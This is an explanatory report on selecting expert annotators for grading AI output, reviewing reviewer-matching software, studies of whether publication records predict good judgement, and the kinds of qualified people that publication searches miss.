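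Two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, ordered only 47% to 55% of the LR-Bench pairs correctly, which is about as good as guessing. Ties probably explain much of this. The models could give only whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so they must often have scored two candidates the same, which does not count as a correct order. Liu and colleagues also report a loss that does not penalise ties, by which both models came close to TF-IDF. The models seem to have been better at spotting clear mismatches than at choosing between two plausible candidates.

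In another test, five master's and PhD students compared lists of three recommended reviewers for 100 papers without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred RATE's list in 42% of cases and TF-IDF's in 8%, and called the rest a tie. The students could see the reviewers' publications, so they were judging the reviewers by their publication records. Liu and colleagues warn that RATE may be less reliable for people who have published little.

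### MERIT: checking each kind of expertise

A single similarity score can't distinguish the expertise a task depends on from incidental overlap. Yang and colleagues give the example of a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark. Specialists in benchmarks and in algorithms may both score highly, but the algorithm specialist is better placed to judge the main contribution.

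In MERIT, a language model writes a rubric for each paper, listing three to six kinds of expertise that a reviewer should have. One or two are "core", with a weight of 5, and the others have a weight of 3 or 4. A second model, the assessor, reads the paper's title, abstract and introduction along with the candidate's publications. It infers what expertise the paper needs without access to the rubric, cites publications as evidence, and accepts or rejects the candidate. It should accept anyone with evidence of at least one core kind of expertise and one other kind.

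The assessor learns by trial and error. A third model compares its analysis with the rubric and gives it a reward:

reward = consistency × (weight of the rubric items covered / total weight)

Consistency is 1 if the decision follows the acceptance rule and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights are 5, 4 and 3 and the analysis covers the first and last, the reward is 8/12, or 0.67, if the decision is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

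An analysis can cover an item by citing a relevant publication or by noting that there is none. For someone like Paul, the highest reward would therefore go to an analysis that notes the lack of evidence for every item and rejects him. The training rewards sound reasoning about publications rather than correctly identifying who is qualified. It also used only candidates with at least three publications.

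Yang and colleagues tested the assessor on 610 pairs from LR-Bench, treating people who had rated themselves 4 or 5 as qualified. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Self-rating of 4 or 5 | Self-rating of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 208 | 127 |
| **Rejected** | 46 | 229 |

Of the 335 people the assessor accepted, 208 considered themselves experts, a precision of 62%. It accepted 208 of the 254 people who considered themselves experts, a recall of 82%. Accepting everyone would have given a precision of 42%, so the assessor helps considerably, but one in six of the people it rejected considered themselves experts.

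When simply asked whether each candidate was suitable, a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, missed only 11 of the 254 self-rated experts but accepted 238 of the 356 other candidates. Its overall accuracy was 59%, compared with the assessor's 72%. A developer who plans to test everyone the software accepts might still prefer it, because the test can screen out people accepted by mistake, while experts the software rejects never get to take it.

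The recall of 82% also applies only to people whom a search had already found through their papers. If many qualified people have no such papers, the system would find much less than 82% of all qualified people.

Yang and colleagues examined examples of both kinds of error. In one false positive, the paper was about estimating a treatment's average effect from observational data, while the candidate had written about "counterfactual explanations" of predictions that banks would fail. Researchers in causal inference also use the word "counterfactual", and the assessor wrongly took the candidate's work as evidence of expertise in that field.

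In one false negative, the paper described a way to edit images with a video-generation model. The assessor rejected a candidate for having no work on video, although they had co-written a paper on a closely related technique, editing objects in still images with diffusion models. So someone with a relevant publication can still be rejected if the software interprets the task too narrowly. These single examples don't show how common each cause is.

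Running the assessor on every candidate would take too much computation for a large conference, so Yang and colleagues used its decisions to train a faster embedding model. This model ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, against 76.9% for RATE on the same test. It worked best with only a person's three most relevant papers, because using one left out useful evidence and using five brought in less relevant work. Neither MERIT nor RATE uses the order of authors, so both could still rate Kai, the statistician on the cold-battery paper, as an expert on battery chemistry.

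### What counts as a correct match?

These accuracy figures depend on what the researchers treated as the right answer. Some used authorship, some asked outside judges, and others asked the people themselves.

Authorship data is easy to collect, but it tests only whether a system can find the author. A system could get a perfect score by ranking the author first and everyone else in random order. It would be useless for most annotation, because the text to be judged often comes from an AI model and the developer has to choose among people who didn't write it. The test can also penalise good recommendations, because a system scores worse if it ranks anyone above an application's author, even people who could judge the application better.

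Outside judges can consider people who did not write the paper. For a 2007 dataset by Mimno and McCallum, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, established researchers judged 650 paper-reviewer pairs from a machine-learning conference. But judges may not know everything a reviewer knows. If they rely on publications, as the students who compared RATE's lists did, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. Agreement between the judges and the software would then show only that both interpreted the record the same way.

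People can report knowledge they never published, but they may overrate or underrate themselves. Some older datasets used bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. A bid mixes expertise with interest, and reviewers usually make it after only a brief look at the paper. Ratings collected after a review avoid this problem but exist only for the papers a reviewer received, so they miss experts whom the software wrongly scored too low to be sent the paper.

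LR-Bench has two further problems. Liu and colleagues' email told people that an algorithm had identified them as potential experts, which may have encouraged higher ratings. The rating scale also refers to publications, so some of the agreement between publications and self-ratings may come from its wording. Level 5 is for people who have recent, highly relevant publications or could write a similar paper, while level 3 is for people who understand the core concepts but have not published or worked on projects in the specific area.

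For choosing annotators, the best of these measures is probably people's ratings of their own expertise after reading the material, provided they have nothing to gain from a high rating. The participants in these studies weren't applying for paid work, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a job applicant would. But a rating is only a prediction of how well someone would judge an item, and it doesn't establish whether people with more expertise on paper actually judge better.

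### A test on annotation

In *Tell Me What You Read*, Yoshikawa, Iwakura and colleagues (2021) came closer to the problem of choosing annotators by measuring annotation work itself. Their annotators marked the names of chemicals in specialist texts. Someone who knows organic compounds well may be less familiar with inorganic ones. Most existing methods estimated an annotator's reliability only after the work was done, so Yoshikawa and colleagues tried to match people with texts beforehand.

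Researchers estimated annotators' expertise in two ways, using information that was easy to get from the annotators. One method used predefined branches of chemistry, and the other compared documents as vectors, much as an embedding model does. Annotation was more accurate when they combined the two. This suggests that broad categories and text similarity each capture something the other misses, and that matching annotators by expertise within a field can improve the resulting data.

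The study supports matching annotators by subfield, but it does not show that publications are the best basis for the match. Marking chemical names is a much narrower task than judging a long answer about chemistry. Someone can recognise a compound's name without knowing whether a claim about its behaviour is true, so the benefit of matching could be larger or smaller for the harder task.

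## Do people with stronger records give better judgements?

Choosing annotators by their publications works only if the publications indicate what people know and people who know more judge more accurately. The matching studies mostly tested whether papers indicate knowledge, often by asking people what they could review. Studies that measured performance directly have mostly found that seniority, citations and reputation predict performance weakly or not at all. They provide much weaker evidence about whether having written a paper on the exact topic predicts it. They also did not measure knowledge separately, so where a strong record failed to predict good judgement, it is often unclear whether the record was a poor indicator of knowledge or greater knowledge did not improve judgement.

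### Estimating facts

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 people at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as public health, frog ecology and weeds. Participants ranged from relative novices with modest training to people with decades of experience, and their publication counts ranged from 0 to 270. Each participant privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and the others would answer test questions about the workshop's topic. The average rating a person received from the others measured their status.

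The participants then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers had taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. They saw the whole group's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and then estimated again.

People largely agreed about who would do well. Self-ratings had a 0.85 correlation with ratings by others, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But status had little to do with accuracy. Across workshops, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 on the first estimates and from −0.12 to 0.47 on the second, where negative values are opposite to the expected direction. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

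A modest relation could easily have been missed in groups this small, since with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Nine of the twelve correlations were in the expected direction, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. Status is therefore probably related to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people, far too little to pick out the best judge in a group.

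Burgman and colleagues conclude that publication records are unreliable predictors of accuracy, but their evidence is indirect. They report how accuracy correlated with experts' status, not with their number of papers, and status correlated significantly with paper counts in only two of the six workshops. The study is good evidence against relying on reputation, but weaker evidence about the value of paper counts.

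### Predicting experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment on how hard people work under different financial and psychological incentives. The experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with their accuracy, but measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability did predict it. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts.

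As a group, the experts forecast the results more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions. This could matter for annotation, because picking the better of two answers is a form of ranking and may require less expertise than rating how good each answer is.

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) found that researchers with a higher h-index were better at forecasting whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. (An h-index of 20 means that someone has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Researchers with more expertise on the specific topic were less accurate. The forecasts covered six findings, and on average the researchers gave a 75% chance of another statistically significant result. Five of the repeat studies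 had reported results, and none succeeded.

Every repeat study failed, so the most pessimistic forecaster would have scored best, whatever they knew about cancer. We therefore can't tell good judgement from general pessimism in these results, which makes them a poor reason to choose annotators by their citations or to avoid specialists. Specialists may have had more faith in work from their own area, and might have scored better if some of the findings had held up.

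Practice at the particular kind of judgement may matter more than citations or specialisation. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, which concerns the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, mentions a group of practised non-experts who appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several forecasts. Burgman and colleagues point to feedback as a likely reason. Weather forecasters improve with experience because they soon find out whether they were right, but a scientist can publish on a subject for decades without such prompt feedback on their estimates.

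### Reviewing manuscripts

Peer review is closer to annotation than forecasting is, because a reviewer reads someone else's work and looks for faults in it. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for a leading journal of emergency medicine about their training and careers. Over four years these reviewers wrote 2,856 reviews, and the journal's editors rated each one from 1 to 5.

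Academic rank, training in reading research critically, and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers at university hospitals did somewhat better than those at other teaching hospitals. Editorial board members were more likely to write an excellent review rather than a satisfactory one. In simple comparisons, reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years did better than those who had finished earlier.

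Even with all these characteristics, Callaham and Tercier could hardly predict who would write a good review. Their model had an "area under the curve" of 0.52 for telling acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, and 0.53 for telling excellent from satisfactory. This figure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen better review above a randomly chosen worse one, so guessing would give 0.50.

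Callaham and Tercier's survey did not cover publications, because extracting them from CVs takes work and people interpret the entries differently. Two of the four earlier studies they summarise did consider publishing. Evans and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, prolific authors were no better at reviewing. Black and colleagues found no association between publication experience and review quality, and the characteristics that were associated with quality explained only 2% of the variation.

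Evans and colleagues also showed that reviewers' characteristics can sometimes predict the quality of their reviews. A reviewer under 40, from a top institution, known personally to the editor and unaware of the authors' identity had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and Callaham and Tercier found nothing similar in their larger study.

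An editor's rating also isn't a direct measure of accuracy, since a thorough and courteous review may score well even if it misses a serious error. Past ratings could still be more useful than a CV. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, García-Doval (2007) asked whether someone who has written one good review will probably write another. A 14-year study summarised in *Peer Review* found that most reviewers' scores fell over time, so a developer who relies on past ratings should keep them up to date. However, a general decline doesn't show whether the better reviewers stayed ahead of the others.

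### Volume, prestige and closeness to the topic

A publication record can be strong because it is long, prestigious, or close to the task. For the earlier question about cold batteries, counting papers on electric transport would favour Tom, who studies charging stations, and counting citations would favour whoever's work was more popular. Only closeness to the task would reliably favour Ines, who has studied the problem.

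Most of the disappointing results above concern volume and prestige. They don't show that closeness to the topic is useless, and some of the studies could not have tested it. For example, the editors in Callaham and Tercier's study had already chosen reviewers partly by how well their expertise matched the manuscript. If nearly all the reviewers knew the topic, differences in review quality had to come from something else, such as effort or scepticism, even if topic knowledge was essential to a good review.

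The cancer study did measure closeness, but its outcomes were one-sided, so the result is hard to interpret. Yoshikawa and colleagues' work on chemical names is more relevant to annotation, and it favours closeness, since matching annotators to texts by subfield improved accuracy.

Entry rules based on publication volume and prestige, such as Yan and colleagues' rule for their coding benchmark, may help establish that someone can read research at all. But there is little reason to think that people who far exceed the requirements make better annotators than people who just meet them.

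### When everyone tested is already an expert

A weak correlation among experts is little evidence of how experts compare with laypeople. Suppose that four chemists have written 5, 10, 20 and 30 papers on batteries, and score 80, 90, 75 and 85 on a test about them. The correlation between papers and scores is about −0.06, so the number of papers looks irrelevant. If we add four people who have never studied chemistry, have no papers, and score 20, 30, 25 and 25, the correlation over all eight people is 0.75.

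Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. The psychologist Cyril Burt called a version of it a "time-honoured fallacy", according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. He was criticising people who judged an entrance examination by how well it predicted the ranking of those who had passed it. That comparison leaves out the candidates who failed, so it can't show how badly they would have done.

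If people were selected on the measure itself, there is a standard correction:

R = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected people, u is the spread of the measure in the whole pool divided by its spread among those selected, and R is the estimated correlation in the whole pool. If r is 0.2 and u is 2, R is about 0.38. The formula assumes the same straight-line relation holds throughout the pool. It also requires a good estimate of the spread among people who were never selected, and *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that researchers often have to guess this from other studies.

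Restriction of range probably affected Callaham and Tercier's results considerably. The journal stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and editors rated only 7% of the reviews in the study as unsatisfactory. The study therefore had little chance of detecting a characteristic that separates competent reviewers from hopeless ones. DellaVigna and Pope's results fit the same pattern, since experts as a group forecast more accurately than non-experts, but citations did not distinguish between experts. Restriction of range explains Burgman and colleagues' results less convincingly, because their workshops included relative novices.

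However, the correction doesn't justify rejecting everyone without papers. If the four unpublished people in the example were industrial battery engineers like Paul and scored 80, 85, 75 and 90, the correlation over all eight people would be close to zero. Whether a missing record predicts poor judgement depends on who the unpublished people are. A developer who advertises for battery specialists will attract more people like Paul than a random sample of the public would.

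### The dispute over climate researchers' records

The most prominent argument about measuring expertise by publications concerned climate change. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) divided 1,372 researchers into those who were convinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming and those who were unconvinced. They counted people as convinced if they had contributed to the physical-science report of the UN's climate panel or signed certain public statements, and as unconvinced if they had signed statements expressing scepticism.

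The main comparison covered people with at least 20 papers on climate. According to Hot Air's *Study* (2010), which relays a description of the analysis, the convinced researchers had written about twice as many climate papers on average. The team also compared each person's four most cited papers in any field, and the convinced group's had about 64% more citations. The first measure reflects how much people have published and, broadly, how close their work is to the topic, while the second measures only prestige.

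Some critics argued that the only relevant experts were people who study how to detect warming and attribute it to a cause. Anderegg and colleagues replied that much of the best evidence comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before such studies began. They added that the stricter rule would not help the critics' case, because it would shrink the convinced group but leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one. They also wanted to avoid subjective decisions about each person's specialism. That was reasonable for comparing two large groups, but a developer has to decide which specialism a question needs.

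Other critics suspected that journals were suppressing sceptical papers, which would make the unconvinced researchers look less expert than they were. Counting more papers could not settle this, so Anderegg and colleagues cited evidence that does not depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had either no documented doctorate or one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% in a sample of publishing climate scientists. Journals may still have been biased, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference in publication records.

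Aarstad objected in a published letter that the dominant view might be wrong. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to Aarstad*, answered that society has to manage the risk now and cannot wait to find out who was right, and that no data supported claims of groupthink. This is a fair answer about climate policy, but it does not show that people with more publications are more often right. Their study could not have shown this, because they never scored anyone's judgements against known answers. The case for human-caused warming rests on physical evidence and does not depend on publication counts.

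Bodenstein (2010) raised another objection in *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility*. The team's response, *Reply to Bodenstein* (2010), dealt with the relative size of the two communities. Size could affect the citation figures because members of a larger community have more colleagues to cite them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse* recounts O'Neill and Boykoff's objection to labels such as "denier" and "contrarian", which they thought would polarise the debate. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) responded in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff* that their methods and results used only the neutral terms "convinced" and "unconvinced".

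The study also left out scientists who had neither signed a statement nor worked on the UN report. Anderegg and colleagues noted that some employers forbid staff to sign such statements, and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". Likewise, a developer should not assume that annotators are unqualified because evidence of their qualifications is missing.

A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, found at least one paper for only 224 of 386 prominent contrarians. It compared these 224 with the 224 most cited climate scientists, who had together published 3.8 times as many papers. Selecting the scientists by citations made a large gap in output almost inevitable. The study's *Addendum* acknowledges that its search could also miss the work of an accomplished scholar in a neighbouring field such as meteorology.

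Even if publication counts are a fair way to compare groups, they are a riskier way to choose individuals. Some people with short records are excellent judges, and some with long records are poor ones. Many of these exceptions cancel out over hundreds of people, but a developer who hires a single annotator may get one of them.

### Which annotation tasks these findings apply to

None of these studies involved people grading AI output, so how far they apply depends on how similar the task is to the ones studied. They apply most directly when annotators have to estimate or predict something, such as whether an AI-written research proposal would work. For such tasks, a developer has little reason to prefer the most cited applicant. The average of several independent judgements will probably be more accurate than one eminent person's opinion.

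Writing a critique of a long answer resembles peer review. Callaham and Tercier's results suggest that once a developer has found several people who know the topic, academic rank is a poor way to choose between them. The results don't support choosing people who don't know the topic, because the journal's editors had already required that knowledge when they chose reviewers.

The findings are least relevant to checking specialised facts. For the stage of the oesophageal tumour in the first section's example, a record of work on such tumours may be very informative. Experience may also count for more where people regularly learn whether they were right. A programmer sees whether a fix stops the program from crashing, and a radiologist may later see the laboratory result for a suspicious scan. Much of this experience never leads to a publication.

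## Which qualified people have no matching record?

Some qualified people have never published on the subject they know. Others have, but the database lacks their papers, the software credits the papers to someone else, or the papers use different words from the task. Nobody knows how many missed people each cause accounts for, because finding out would require testing many people who have no matching record. Researchers have measured several of the causes separately, though, and one conference tried out newcomers whom its usual rules would mostly have turned away.

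### People who are new to a field

A doctoral student may understand a subject well long before publishing anything on it, because research takes time and peer review can add months. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such people could review for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The organisers had invited about two-thirds of that year's 3,012 regular reviewers because of their experience, good past reviews or a senior colleague's recommendation. The rest were volunteers, accepted only if they had at least two papers at leading machine-learning venues and had reviewed for such a venue before.

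For the experiment, the team wrote to mailing lists at five leading American universities, mainly to reach master's students and junior PhD students. Two hundred people signed up, and nobody screened their CVs. The team asked 187 of them to each review one of 19 unpublished papers as if for the conference, and 134 did. The papers' authors rated the reviews of 14 papers, and the team or an outside specialist assessed the reviews of all 19. The team then invited the 52 people whose reviews every evaluator had found excellent, and all 52 accepted.

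During the conference, the team also gave the newcomers a senior researcher to consult, examples of how to lead a discussion among reviewers, and extra reminders. Many of the newcomers' initial reviews discussed a paper's authors instead of the paper, so the team asked them to correct this.

| | Newcomers | Regular pool |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of review, from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Length of review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
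| Submitted at least one review on time | 92% | 81% |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Updated the review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Self-rated expertise, from 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |

The senior reviewers who rated quality did not know which reviewers were newcomers. Regular reviewers from the same five universities averaged 2.11 for quality, so studying at a strong university does not fully explain the newcomers' lead.

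The newcomers had other advantages. Each reviewed three papers, while regular reviewers averaged 5.4. The team assigned the newcomers' papers by hand, and these matched their interests and past work more closely. People may also try harder the first time they review for a big conference. At another machine-learning conference that year, first-time reviewers wrote slightly better reviews than experienced ones. The senior reviewers also had no definition of quality, so they may have rewarded length.

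The 52 were also the best of 134 volunteers from a few elite universities, and they then received mentoring, so their success doesn't show that people without records generally review as well as people with them. It is also weak evidence about people who have published nothing, because 77% of the 52 had at least one publication, leaving only about a dozen with none. The experiment does show that a publication rule can turn away people who, with some help, do the work well, since only 23% of the 52 had the two papers at leading venues that the conference required of volunteers.

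Another comparison avoids the problem of mentoring by using only the trial reviews. Of the 134 people who wrote one, 24% met the two-paper requirement. Based on the published percentages, about 12 of the 32 people who met it earned an invitation (38%), as did about 40 of the 102 who did not (39%). The evaluators did not see who met the requirement. Within this group, the requirement did not help predict who would write an excellent review. It might be more useful in a more varied group, since nearly everyone here was studying a related subject at a strong university.

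### Researchers who work for companies

Experienced researchers can also disappear from the record when they change employers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% worked in industry (any employer outside higher education), but industry accounted for only about 32% of AI papers. The average academic therefore produced about four and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher.

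This is partly because people publish less once they leave academia. Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average after the move. Someone who had been writing two papers a year would drop to 0.7. RATE, the matching system that reads only the past two years of a person's papers, would then have one or two papers to read instead of four.

Searching patents as well as papers would find some of these people. Researchers who moved to industry obtained over six times as many patents a year as before, but relatively few of them accounted for the increase. They became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper and only 6 points more likely to patent, so many of them probably stopped doing either.

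These figures also leave out anyone who joined a company straight from university and never published, because Akcigit and colleagues count a person as a researcher only from their first paper.

More recent evidence comes from a study of 317 AI start-ups, all private companies worth over a billion dollars, described by Xu Yue (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints in which a company's own researcher had played a leading role. They found 2,077, but more than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more publications.

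The count of eight does not estimate how many people at OpenAI could judge a hard question about AI. Many employees do other kinds of work, five papers is a high bar, and the count leaves out papers that employees wrote at earlier jobs or contributed to without leading. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their results.

AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance, whereas patents can protect a drug company's published findings, according to Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher whom Xu cites. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that in early 2024 top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. These employees may well be the best judges available for a question about training very large models.

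### Practitioners, teachers and readers

Many skilled people have no papers because writing them was never part of their job. The first section described a question about exercises for a singing class with a teenager whose voice had stayed high after puberty. A speech therapist who has treated dozens of such teenagers could probably judge an answer, but therapists keep their notes in patients' files. Writing papers isn't part of the job for tax advisers, electricians or most programmers either. There seems to be no good figure for how many qualified practitioners lack papers, and it must vary a lot between occupations.

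Even teachers at universities may have no matching record. In *Enhancing Research Information Systems with Identification of Domain Experts*, Shahi and Hummel (2024) describe a search engine they built for experts at their university of applied sciences in Mannheim, Germany. Their software looked up all 188 professors on Google Scholar and obtained usable data for 28, mostly in computer science and biotechnology. Some of the other 160 have surely published but may not have a Google Scholar profile. Research has also only slowly gained importance at smaller institutions of this kind, where professors spend much of their time teaching.

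Shahi and Hummel suggest that papers mostly cover a scientist's latest results, while much of their more fundamental knowledge is in teaching materials, which universities rarely publish. They offer this as a reasonable assumption and did not test it. If they are right, this matters for annotation because many chatbot questions are closer to a textbook than to a research paper. A lecturer who has taught thermodynamics for twenty years could judge most questions about heat engines, even if all her papers are about one unusual alloy.

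Knowledge from reading leaves even less of a record. The computer scientists in the third section's study felt fully able to review some papers that they had only read. They had publications that a system could compare with the task, but a well-read amateur or a science journalist may have none.

### Papers that the search misses or credits to someone else

Even people who have published can have no matching record. In Mannheim, the software found links to 420 papers but could download only 268, mainly because of paywalls. Titles and abstracts are usually free, so paywalls are a bigger problem for systems that read full texts.

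Coverage is also uneven. The large databases are strongest on journal articles in English and weaker on regional journals and books. A historian who wrote the standard book on Indonesian land law, in Indonesian, may have almost nothing in the database that a developer searches. Date limits can hide older work too, as they did for one of the astronomers in the telescope study.

Missing scores are common even among people with long records. At the machine-learning conference that tried out newcomers, 706 of the 3,012 regular reviewers (23%) had no similarity score. Most of them must have published, since the organisers had chosen them largely for their experience. Only four of the 52 newcomers (8%) lacked a score, so a missing score was associated with more experience.

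A paper may also be in the database but not be linked to the right person. Akcigit and colleagues found at least one author in the employment records for 81% of papers, but matched only 63% of all author-paper pairs. They expect some misses among doctoral students, whose grants do not always appear in those records. Linking papers to employment records is harder than grouping papers by author, so a reviewer-matching system should lose fewer people. But it faces the same difficulty with common surnames, names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and people who change their names, who in many countries are mostly women.

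### Different words for the same subject

The most detailed evidence on what software misses comes from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Its staff directory lets people choose their areas of expertise from an alphabetical list of more than 2,000. Berendsen, de Rijke and colleagues (2013), in *On the Assessment of Expertise Profiles*, studied 761 staff members, who had chosen an average of 6.4 areas each. The researchers used software to suggest up to 100 areas to each person, based on their publications, the student theses they had supervised, their course descriptions and their own research summaries. The 239 people who checked their suggestions accepted an average of 8.6 each.

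The rise from 6.4 to 8.6 is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The second figure covers fewer people, and it leaves out areas that someone had listed but the software had failed to suggest. Berendsen and colleagues therefore also combined both lists for each of the 239 and worked out where the areas came from:

| Who found the area | Average share of a person's areas |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the software | 46% |
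| Only the software | 35% |
| Only the person | 19% |

People overlooked about a third of the areas they later accepted as their own, so a short list of self-reported expertise is incomplete too. The software missed about a fifth. In 36% of their comments, staff complained that the software had not suggested a key area, although dissatisfied people may have been more likely to comment.

The software would probably have missed more in a wider group. Everyone in the study had at least one document for it to analyze, and the comparison of 239 people left out anyone for whom it had suggested none of the areas they had already listed.

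In *On the Biased Assessment of Expert Finding Systems*, Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2024) used the same data to see what the software had missed. They identified 290 niche topics, such as cognitive linguistics and extreme value theory, that two or three of the 239 people had listed. For just 125 of these topics (43%), the software had suggested the topic to everyone who had listed it.

A topic counts as a failure if the software missed even one of the two or three people who had listed it, so a 57% failure rate for topics doesn't mean that it missed 57% of the people. Suppose it catches each person 71% of the time, which is roughly what the table above implies for areas that people had listed themselves (46 out of 65). It would then catch both people for about half of the two-person topics and all three for 36% of the three-person topics, and the 43% success rate lies between these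 figures.

The software tended to miss areas of expertise whose names rarely appeared in a person's documents. It combined the results of eight methods, all of which estimated expertise from how often the words in a topic's name occurred in those documents. An economist who always wrote about "bidding" might therefore never receive the suggestion "auction theory". Decorte and colleagues confirmed this pattern by calculating TF-IDF scores for the areas that people had listed themselves. The scores were much higher for areas the software had also suggested than for those it had missed.

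At least five people had listed each of 17 areas, but the software suggested none of these areas to the people who had listed them. One was computer science, which the software suggested to 71 other people but to none of the eight who had listed it, perhaps because computer scientists rarely need to name their own discipline. Seven of the 17 areas had only a Dutch name, so the four methods that searched for English names could not find them.

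The missed areas then distorted later tests, because researchers used the accepted suggestions as an answer key for comparing expert-finding systems. Decorte and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with ColBERT, a neural network that compares the meanings of passages. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the system ranked the right people closer to the top.

| Answer key and search terms | BM25 | ColBERT |
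|---|---|---|
| Areas that staff had listed themselves | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Suggestions that staff had accepted | 56.6 | 46.5 |
| Accepted suggestions, searched for by a synonym | 31.7 | 34.2 |

BM25 gained so much in the second row because the answer key leaves out experts whom BM25 also misses. For example, the software never suggested auction theory to the economist who writes about bidding, so the answer key lists her as a non-expert. BM25 misses her too, and this is scored as correct. ColBERT may match bidding with auctions and rank her highly, but this is scored as an error even though she is an expert. When Decorte and colleagues replaced each topic's name with a synonym, BM25 lost its lead.

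A language model wrote most of the synonyms, with limited checks, so poor synonyms may explain some of the fall in both scores. ColBERT's lead of two or three points in the other rows is too small to show that it is much better. But BM25's lead of ten points appeared only when the answer key came from software with the same weakness. The same could happen to a developer who builds a list of known experts with one word-matching system and then uses that list to test another.

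Obscurity alone does not explain why the topics were missed. Decorte and colleagues built a second set of suggestions without using anyone's documents, based on which topics people tended to list together and which had similar names. They removed each niche topic from the lists of the people who had chosen it, then checked whether the new method would suggest it back to them. It did so for everyone in 235 of the 290 cases (81%). However, the method can only help people who have already listed something, and nobody asked the staff whether its other suggestions were correct.

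### Which groups are missing

Most of the larger gaps in the records affect particular groups, so the people a search finds can differ from those it misses. Some gaps are close to random, such as a single paper behind a publisher's paywall. If all gaps were random, the people found would be much like those missed, and the developer would only have fewer to choose from.

At Tilburg, the software drew up better profiles for professors than for lecturers or PhD students, partly because more professors had written a summary of their own research (73%, compared with 53% of PhD students). On a scale from 0 to 1, the software scored 0.39 for people with a summary and 0.30 for people without one. The number of documents a person had did not explain the gap between senior and junior staff.

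In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. A search limited to recent papers will therefore miss some of the people who had the strongest records a few years earlier.

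Inferring qualifications from publications systematically misses newcomers, company researchers, practitioners, people who mainly teach, and people who publish in poorly covered languages or formats. It also misses specialists whose vocabulary differs from the wording of the task. Errors in matching people to their publications are less systematic, but they affect people with common surnames more.

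These gaps can remove a whole kind of knowledge from the pool. Paul's colleagues in the car maker's battery laboratory work under the same secrecy, so a search that misses him probably misses all of them. The developer could add hundreds more academics who study batteries and still have nobody who knows what goes wrong on a production line in winter.

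## What goes wrong when "no evidence" is recorded as "unqualified"?

When a search finds nothing about Paul, the battery engineer, the developer still has a field to fill in. If the field allows only "qualified" and "unqualified", Paul gets the same entry as someone who failed a test on batteries. Software trained on these entries learns to reject people like him, and anyone who uses them to check a matching system will count the system as wrong when it selects him. Nobody is likely to notice the error, because Paul gets no work that could reveal it.

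### Positive-unlabelled data

Records like these are positive-unlabelled data, in which some positives are marked and everything else is unmarked. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as a common example. These records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. Someone with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy, or may have diabetes and not have seen a doctor. Similarly, an annotator with no mark may be unqualified, or may have expertise that the records miss.

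According to Bekker and Davis, the simplest and most naive assumption is that everything unmarked is negative. People often make it anyway because most software for sorting things into two classes has to learn from examples of both.

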